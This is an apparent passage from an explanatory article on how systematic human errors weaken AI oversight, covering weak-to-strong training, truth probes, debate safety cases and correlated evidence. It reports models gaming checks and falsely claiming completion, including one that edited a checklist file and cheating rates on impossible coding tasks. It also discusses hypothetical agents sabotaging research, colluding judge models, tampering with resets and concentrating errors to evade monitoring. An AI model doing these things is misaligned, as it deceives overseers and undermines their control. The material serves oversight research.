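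Students usually did better than their supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model performed roughly as well as GPT-3.5 when training also encouraged it to be confident in its own answers. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. But Burns and colleagues warned that future systems might imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's errors, because the text they learn from is full of human judgements.

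How easy a supervisor's errors are to imitate can matter more than how common they are. Suppose a supervisor answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the student would get all of them right if it trained on correct labels. If the 300 errors have no pattern, a good student may learn to ignore them and reach a performance gap recovered (PGR) close to 100%. If all 300 follow a simple rule, such as accepting any claim that comes with a citation, the student can learn the rule as easily as the task and end up with a PGR of zero.

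A student can also have a high PGR and still copy the errors that matter most for oversight. Suppose that 250 of the supervisor's 300 errors have no pattern and 50 follow the citation rule. A student that ignores the 250 but copies the 50 scores 95%, for a PGR of 25/30, or 83%. Its PGR on the 50 questions where the supervisor errs systematically is zero. Researchers should therefore report the PGR separately for questions on which the supervisor makes predictable errors.

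Theoretical work supports the concern about systematic errors. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses three ways of learning from weak labels. In the paper's framework, none reliably reaches the right answer, even with unlimited data. One method combines the weak labels with data from a different source, but if both are biased, no mixture of them will generally be correct. For example, if the true value is 10 and the two sources average 12 and 13, every weighted average of them is at least 12. The paper proposes an alternative with better theoretical properties but describes it as impractical to implement.

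Results can also be worse when the student is given data unfamiliar to its supervisors. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that simple weak-to-strong training then often left the student less accurate than its supervisors (a negative PGR). Their alternative uses several weak models and learns during training how much weight to give each. It did more than 30% better than other methods on the unfamiliar data and gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it probably depends on the supervisors making different mistakes, because no choice of weights removes an error they all share.

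AI agents now do research on weak-to-strong generalisation. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* reports that Wen and colleagues had agents optimise for PGR in 2026. The measure suits automation because a computer can calculate it after every experiment. But calculating it requires correct labels, so agents can only search for good methods on tasks where overseers already know the answers. A method that scores well on those tasks may fail where human errors are more predictable. The paper also warns that agents will eventually design such measures as well as optimise for them, and any flaw in a measure would then affect all the research that relies on it.

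### Training only on easy questions

When judges make errors on hard questions, developers can train the system only on questthat judges answer reliably and hope that it applies what it learned to harder ones. For example, a model might be trained on easy mathematics problems and then be given difficult ones. The main advantage over weak-to-strong training is that the training labels contain few errors for the model to imitate.

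There is some evidence that this works. Lang and Forré cite experiments by Hase and colleagues (2024) in which language models trained on easy science and mathematics questions also did well on hard ones. This may have worked only because the models had already learned the relevant knowledge from ordinary text, in which case the easy questions mostly taught them to use it. That would still be useful, but not for questions whose answers nobody has written down.

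Agreement between judges is a poor guide to which questions are easy, because judges can make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge has a 95% chance of being right on each of 900 questions, and a 95% chance of being wrong on each of another 100 because they share a misconception. If the developers keep only the questions on which five judges agree, they keep about 77% of each group, so about 10% of the remaining labels are still wrong, even though the agreement makes them look more trustworthy. The developers need evidence that doesn't depend on the same judges, such as expert answers to a sample of each type of question.

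Even when a system is trained on perfect labels, someone has to know whether the training carried over to the intended task. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of training a system to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design a better test. Although the two tasks seem closely related, the system may learn a poor measure of honesty if the existing tests don't measure it well. Nobody can check the new test directly without already knowing how to judge it.

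The same paper responds to the argument that training on enough tasks with checkable answers will produce good judgement everywhere. The evidence offered for this is that AI models already write well, although no formula defines good writing. The paper replies that people can recognise good writing, so human feedback on it is reliable. Success at writing is therefore weak evidence that models will do well on tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong.

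One way to test the idea is to use research finished after a model's training data ends, so that the testers know the results but the model does not. Researchers could train models on different sets of easier tasks and see which set best prepares them for the kinds of judgement that the research required. This would measure generalisation only to problems that people have solved, and someone would still have to argue that unsolved problems are similar.

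### Reading honesty from inside the model

A system's internal activity might show when it gives an answer it represents as false. Researchers record a model's internal activity while it processes statements they know are true or false, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. If the probe also works on statements that people can't check, an overseer could use it to question the system's answers without relying on human judges.

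Anthropic lists several studies from 2022 to 2024 that found internal representations of truth in language models and used them to classify or steer what the models wrote. According to Lang and Forré, a probe could in some cases predict whether a statement was true even when the model's output was false. Models may also be less able to manipulate their internal activity than their answers, which is why Anthropic considers probes promising for monitoring.

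The main problem is that a probe may detect something that coincides with truth only on the training statements. Suppose a model represents both whether a statement is true and whether people would believe it. On 1,000 statements that people label correctly, these two features match, so we can't tell from the labels which one the probe has learned. The features differ only where people are wrong, and such statements are either missing from the training data or wrongly labelled. The same ambiguity arises in Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, where reading Alice's program helps only if someone knows what its variables mean.

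Some methods use no labels and look for a feature that behaves consistently, such as one that gives opposite values to a statement and its negation. But people's beliefs can also be consistent, even when they are wrong. Someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will also reject the claim that it isn't.

Statements that people commonly misjudge but experts judge correctly can separate the two explanations. If the probe's output matches the experts' answers on these statements, it is probably not just detecting what people believe. The tests for shared error described earlier could supply suitable statements. The set should include errors that the model has learned to exploit, since a model might represent a common misconception as false but fail to represent a flaw that training has taught it to overlook.

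Probes can also fail on data that differ from their training data. Researchers usually train probes on statements written for that purpose, and Anthropic warns that these probes may not work on a model's own outputs. A probe also can't find a right answer that the system doesn't represent.

### A testbed for exploitable errors

All these methods need testing on errors that are both systematic and exploitable, because success against random errors is weak evidence of success against these. Anthropic has proposed building testbeds for this purpose. A testbed would need a student model, a true reward R* that researchers can compute, and a reward R with systematic errors that the student can learn to exploit. The challenge is to use the student's knowledge to build a reward R′ that is closer to R* than R is.

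Researchers could first train the student on R and confirm that its score on R rises while its true reward, measured by R*, falls or stagnates. A second team, without access to R*, would then try to build R′. To test whether the repair worked, researchers would train a new copy of the student on R′ and score it with R*. This new round of training is necessary because an R′ that is closer to R* on ordinary answers may still have flaws that only optimisation exposes.

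Several existing experiments contain parts of this design. Lang and Forré describe work by Cloud and colleagues (2024) in which an artificial overseer couldn't see whether a system had reached a good diamond or a bad ghost. In the baseline version, the system learned to approach the ghost. They also describe an experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024) in which a language model altered a file so that an unfinished checklist appeared complete, and its artificial evaluator didn't notice. Both experiments produced exploitable errors in cases where the right answer was known.

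In their four simulations, Lang and colleagues came closer to testing the whole proposal, because they also tried to repair the reward and then measured the resulting behaviour. But their systems chose between a handful of actions, and the researchers supplied the judge's beliefs instead of having to discover them. A more demanding test would use a capable language model and errors measured in real people. It would also hide some kinds of error from the team building the repair, since a method designed around a known mistake may not work on others.

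## Deciding whether the remaining error is acceptable

All the methods described so far leave some human error in place, so someone has to decide whether a system is safe enough to use anyway. One tool for this is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined such an argument for an AI system trained through debate. They call it a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, and they conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

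### Where human error enters the argument

In their scenario, an AI company uses an agent for its own AI research, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The company trains it with prover–estimator debate, and the argument that it is safe rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the debaters to play the debate game well.
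2. A system that plays the game well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that share below a set limit while the system is in use.
4. A system that stays below the limit can't cause unacceptable harm.

Human error matters most for the claim that good play leads to right answers. A debate is a shortcut to the verdict people would reach by judging every question in the tree, so the company has to show that this verdict would be right. In the sketch, a model that simulates human judges decides the debates, which could add further error. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, so they ask for limits only on systematic error.

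| What the company must show | Proposed evidence | Gaps that Buhl and colleagues acknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgements have bounded systematic error compared with the truth | Trial debates, comparison with known answers in areas such as mathematics, and elsewhere a check that judgements look reasonable and avoid known biases | Results on checkable questions may not transfer to others, judges may have biases nobody knows about, and nobody knows how low the error has to be |
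| The simulated judge has bounded systematic error compared with human judgements | Tests showing that the judge model lacks the ability to plan and deceive well enough to misrepresent people on purpose | The argument may fail once judge models are capable enough |

If people are wrong on at most 0.4% of questions and the simulated judge departs from them on at most another 0.4%, the simulated judge is wrong on at most 0.8%. In the earlier example of a three-level debate, that was about the highest error rate certain to be tolerable. The example used different debate rules and ideal debaters, but it gives a rough idea of what error rate is low enough. Showing with 95% confidence that people are wrong on less than 0.4% of questions would take about 750 test questions without a single error.

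The limit on the simulated judge is easier to test, because the test doesn't require known answers. Testers can put the same questions to people and count how often the model's answer differs from theirs. They need to use questions that trained debaters produce, since a model that imitates people well on ordinary questions may imitate them badly on strange ones. Buhl and colleagues worry most about a judge model that deliberately misrepresents people, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. Such a model could imitate people faithfully whenever it recognised a test.

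The verdict can be false even if judges answer every question correctly. A debater could use "safe" to mean "passed the company's tests" in one part of an argument and "unable to cause harm" in another, and a judge who sees only one part at a time might not notice the switch. Cross-examination lets the opponent expose this kind of inconsistency, but prover–estimator debate doesn't.

Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be among the hardest parts of the safety case. They chose AI research partly because moral and emotional biases probably matter less there, though cognitive biases and faulty reasoning remain.

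### Why the sketch covers only low-stakes use

The argument applies only to low-stakes use, a term from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for settings in which a few decisions can do only a little damage. The company can then let the system make mistakes and correct them through further training before much harm builds up. Ignoring constant factors, Buhl and colleagues put the total loss, compared with a fully aligned system, at no more than

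Dk√T + DfT

Here D is the most damage a single decision can do, k is the delay before retraining, T is the number of decisions, and f is the share of decisions the system still gets wrong after training. The table gives both parts of the loss per decision when k is 10 and f is 1%.

| Number of decisions (T) | Loss while training catches up (Dk/√T) | Loss from remaining errors (Df) |
|---|---|---|
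| 10,000 | 0.1 D | 0.01 D |
| 1 million | 0.01 D | 0.01 D |
| 100 million | 0.001 D | 0.01 D |

Continued training reduces the first kind of loss but not the second, because it relies on the same judges and so leaves their shared errors in place. The only ways to reduce the second are to improve the judgements or to keep D small.

The company in the sketch tries to keep D small by confining the agent to an offline data centre. A separate copy of the system advises developers but can't run any code. The confined agent does one or two weeks of human work in perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the data centre. Before anyone uses the paper, the company holds several debates about whether it is sound, and discards it if it fails any of them. Repeating the debate, like adding judges to a panel, does little to catch a flaw that exploits an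 error judges share.

Since nobody can tell where the judges fail, Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error does as much damage as a hostile system could cause with it. The safety case then depends on whether the agent is likely to get away with as many bad actions as sabotage requires. Suppose a run involves 1,000 actions, sabotage requires five bad ones, and bad actions occur independently. The chance of five or more in a run is about 0.4% if 0.1% of actions are bad, and about 97% if 1% are.

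The 0.4% figure holds only if the errors are spread out at random. An error rate of 0.1% allows 1,000 bad actions over 1,000 runs, which is enough for five in each of 200 runs. An agent that could concentrate its errors might sabotage 20% of its runs without exceeding the average error rate. Resetting the data centre is meant to prevent coordination between runs, but Buhl and colleagues note that the agent might interfere with the reset and that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

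The argument fails when one error is enough to cause a disaster. With an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one bad action in 1,000 is 63%, and reducing that chance to 1% requires an error rate of about one in 100,000. Retraining doesn't help because it comes after the damage. A system that behaves well in training but badly in use would need only one opportunity to cause a disaster, so the company would need separate evidence that its system won't behave this way.

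Buhl and colleagues offer two tentative ideas for high-stakes use. The company could hold debates about possible actions before the system takes any of them. They also see some hope that people are better at noticing serious errors than minor ones, so that the errors that remain do little harm. Testers can check this by planting errors of different sizes. In the EduPanel study described earlier, judges caught larger errors more often but still missed 45% of the largest.

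In an online comment, Buhl, writing as Marie_DB, agreed that the low-stakes claim was the weakest part of the sketch, because the safeguards may not stay in place. The system might persuade people to relax them, or tamper with its own retraining inside the offline data centre. An assessor therefore has to examine the company's security and discipline as closely as the judges' accuracy.

### Setting the error bound

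Irving's rule lets one debater overrule the judges on a limited share of questions, ε. In the comments on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε, since experiments can't verify it for the many questions that have no known answers.

Irving replied that overseers could sometimes check quick judgements against slower, more expensive ones if they know which distribution of questions to sample from. He acknowledged that this is hard to know.

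Comparing quick judgements with slow ones also doesn't fully determine how often the quick ones are wrong. If the two differ on a share d of questions, and the slow ones are wrong on a share r, the error rate of the quick ones lies between d − r and d + r. A difference of 1% is therefore reassuring only if r is small, and overseers can't measure r on questions without known answers. They can argue that r is small, for example because the slower judges turned out to be right on similar questions once the answers became known, but this assumes that the judges' accuracy on those questions carries over to the ones without known answers.

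Irving's other suggestion was to set ε according to how much useful work the system can still do. Overseers would raise ε until the debates began to slow progress on a real task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it slightly. He admitted this option "isn't amazing" but expected developers would have to set many safety parameters this way.

Tuning ε this way shows how much error the task can tolerate, but not how much judges make. Suppose research goes well with ε at 2% and begins to suffer at 3%, so the overseers choose 2%. If judges are wrong on 4% of questions, the guarantee no longer holds, but the tuning would not reveal this. Research might even appear to go better than it should, because the overseers would count some false claims as progress. And if the task has few well-supported arguments, the tuning will produce a low ε however unreliable the judges are.

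Tuning is still useful for finding the largest practical bound, which overseers can then compare with an independent estimate of the judges' error rate. If the bound is 2% and careful tests suggest an error rate of at most 1%, there is some room for mistakes in the tests. If the tests suggest 4%, these debate rules can't be both safe and useful for that task, and the overseers need better judges or different rules. Without an independent estimate, overseers can say they have chosen the most cautious practical setting, but not that it is safe.

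Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, wanted a richer theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or stressed, and manipulation can make their mistakes predictable. An ε measured in a calm experiment may therefore be too low for people who have been judging debates all day.

### When many studies mislead together

A safety decision usually rests on many studies, and AI agents increasingly help to produce them. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Buhl, Pfau, Irving and Aleksandr Bowkis consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next one is safe. They argue that the result could be a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

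Part of their argument is the point above that training leaves the errors reviewers are least likely to catch. In the earlier example with 50 obvious and 50 subtle errors, reviewers would find 45 errors in the first round, about 12 in the second and about 6 in the third. An assessor who saw only these counts would think the work had improved greatly, although about 40 of the 50 subtle errors would remain in the third round.

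AI agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no person would make them. In one example from the paper, an agent testing whether a model is scheming puts "scheming test" in a filename, which reveals the test to the model. A large volume of AI-written research also pressures reviewers to work quickly. Many of the errors are still easy to catch. The paper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29% of samples. Both models have since been superseded. The concern is about research that can't be checked by running a test.

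Science has often recovered from errors that whole fields shared. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But such correction takes time and depends on people discovering their mistakes without serious harm. If a mistaken safety assessment leads a company to deploy a dangerous system, the first evidence of the mistake could be a catastrophe.

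In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith argued that much empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. That record is a good reason to trust careful reviews of individual experiments, such as checks that the code did what the report claims. But it gives us less reason to trust a judgement about what those experiments imply for a more capable system, because no quick experiment can correct that judgement.

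Correlated evidence causes trouble even when every individual study is competent. Suppose a system is dangerous and ten studies examine it, each with a 10% chance of misleading readers into thinking it is safe. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is 0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same assumption, such as a particular theory of how AI agents behave. If the assumption has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten studies mislead when it is, the chance becomes

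0.05 + 0.95 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 5%

This is 500 million times higher than before, and adding another ninety studies that rely on the same assumption would not reduce it. (The percentages are invented, but the paper describes a case like this.)

Checking the studies one at a time would not reveal the problem. If each study's own chance of misleading were 5.3% instead of 10%, the shared assumption would raise its total risk back to 10%. A reviewer would find ten studies that were each 90% reliable, as in the independent case, but the chance that all ten mislead would still be about 5%.

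Comparing studies in pairs can also miss a connection between their errors. Suppose three studies have four equally likely outcomes: all of them mislead, only the first does, only the second does, or only the third does. Each study misleads half the time, and any two both mislead a quarter of the time, as they would if they were independent. But all three mislead together a quarter of the time, which is twice as often as independent studies would.

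The connections can come from agents that share weights and training data, from reviewers who share biases, or from methods that many studies use. They can also change suddenly. If a new system learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

Reviewers who know that some AI-written research is wrong, but not which papers, can still partly protect themselves by giving all of it less weight. A million AI-written papers might then change their minds only as much as a few thousand papers by people would. In that case, the main harm from unreliable research would be wasted effort, and people would stay close to their earlier beliefs instead of becoming overconfident.

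This is a strong reply to the worry about undetected errors in individual papers, but it works for correlated evidence only if reviewers discount the whole body of work together. Someone who gave each of the ten studies a 50% chance of misleading would still put the chance that all ten mislead at 0.1%. To reach the right figure of 5%, they would have to give each study a 74% chance, or 97% if there were 100 studies. It is easier to ask what the studies have in common and how likely that is to be wrong. On that basis, the ten studies are worth only about 1.3 independent ones. Engineers who write safety cases can map such dependencies in a Bayesian belief network, but only those that someone has thought of.

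*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* proposes several tests of these problems. As in the tests described earlier, the right answers would come from experts or from research finished after a model's training data ends:

- Testers could give agents sets of correlated events to predict, to find out whether they combine related evidence correctly.
- A red team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, while a blue team tries to find them with AI help. This would show which errors survive which kinds of review.
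- Non-experts could work with agents on research problems that others have already solved, with different team structures and review methods, to find out which arrangements lead to the right results.
- An agent could replace a large body of research with a few new studies that contain the same information. Another agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone.

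The red-team exercise would be most useful to an assessor, because it tests the company's own review process against errors designed to get past it. Replacing many studies with a few would give people less to read and might make a shared assumption easier to notice. But a condensed version that predicts the original conclusions perfectly will also reproduce any mistake they share.

### What an assessor should ask to see

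An assessor might work for the developer, a regulator or an outside auditor. The list below starts with how much harm an error can do, because that determines how strong the rest of the evidence has to be.

1. **The cost of an error.** What is the worst result of one wrong verdict, and how many wrong verdicts would it take to cause unacceptable harm? If the answer is one, an average error rate is not enough, however low it is.
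2. **The largest tolerable error rate.** The developer should derive this from the oversight method and the use, and write it down before testing the judges.
3. **The measured error rate, with its uncertainty.** Compare the upper end of the plausible range with the tolerable rate. "No errors in 100 questions" is compatible with an error rate of nearly 3%.
4. **Where the test questions came from.** They should include questions and answers produced by the trained system, with new ones after each round of training.
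5. **Results for each question.** Ask how many questions most judges got wrong under most wordings, and how many disputed questions the testers removed.
6. **The effect of AI help.** Ask how accurate judges are when the AI system is wrong, both with its help and without it.
7. **A comparison between simulated judges and people.** Add the disagreement between them to the people's own error rate.
8. **Reasons to expect the results to transfer.** For questions without known answers, ask who made the reference judgements, and how they did on similar questions that have since been settled.
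9. **The judges' working conditions.** Time limits, workload and exposure to persuasive arguments should be the same in the test as in real use.
10. **The assumptions that studies share.** For each one, ask how likely it is to be false and what the safety estimate would be if it were.
11. **Attempts to defeat the review.** Ask what share of deliberately hidden errors the reviewers found, and what the missed ones had in common.
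12. **Proof that the safeguards are in place.** Someone outside the project should verify the isolation, the resets and the continued training.
13. **A result that would stop the deployment.** If the developer can't name one, the tests have no bearing on the decision.
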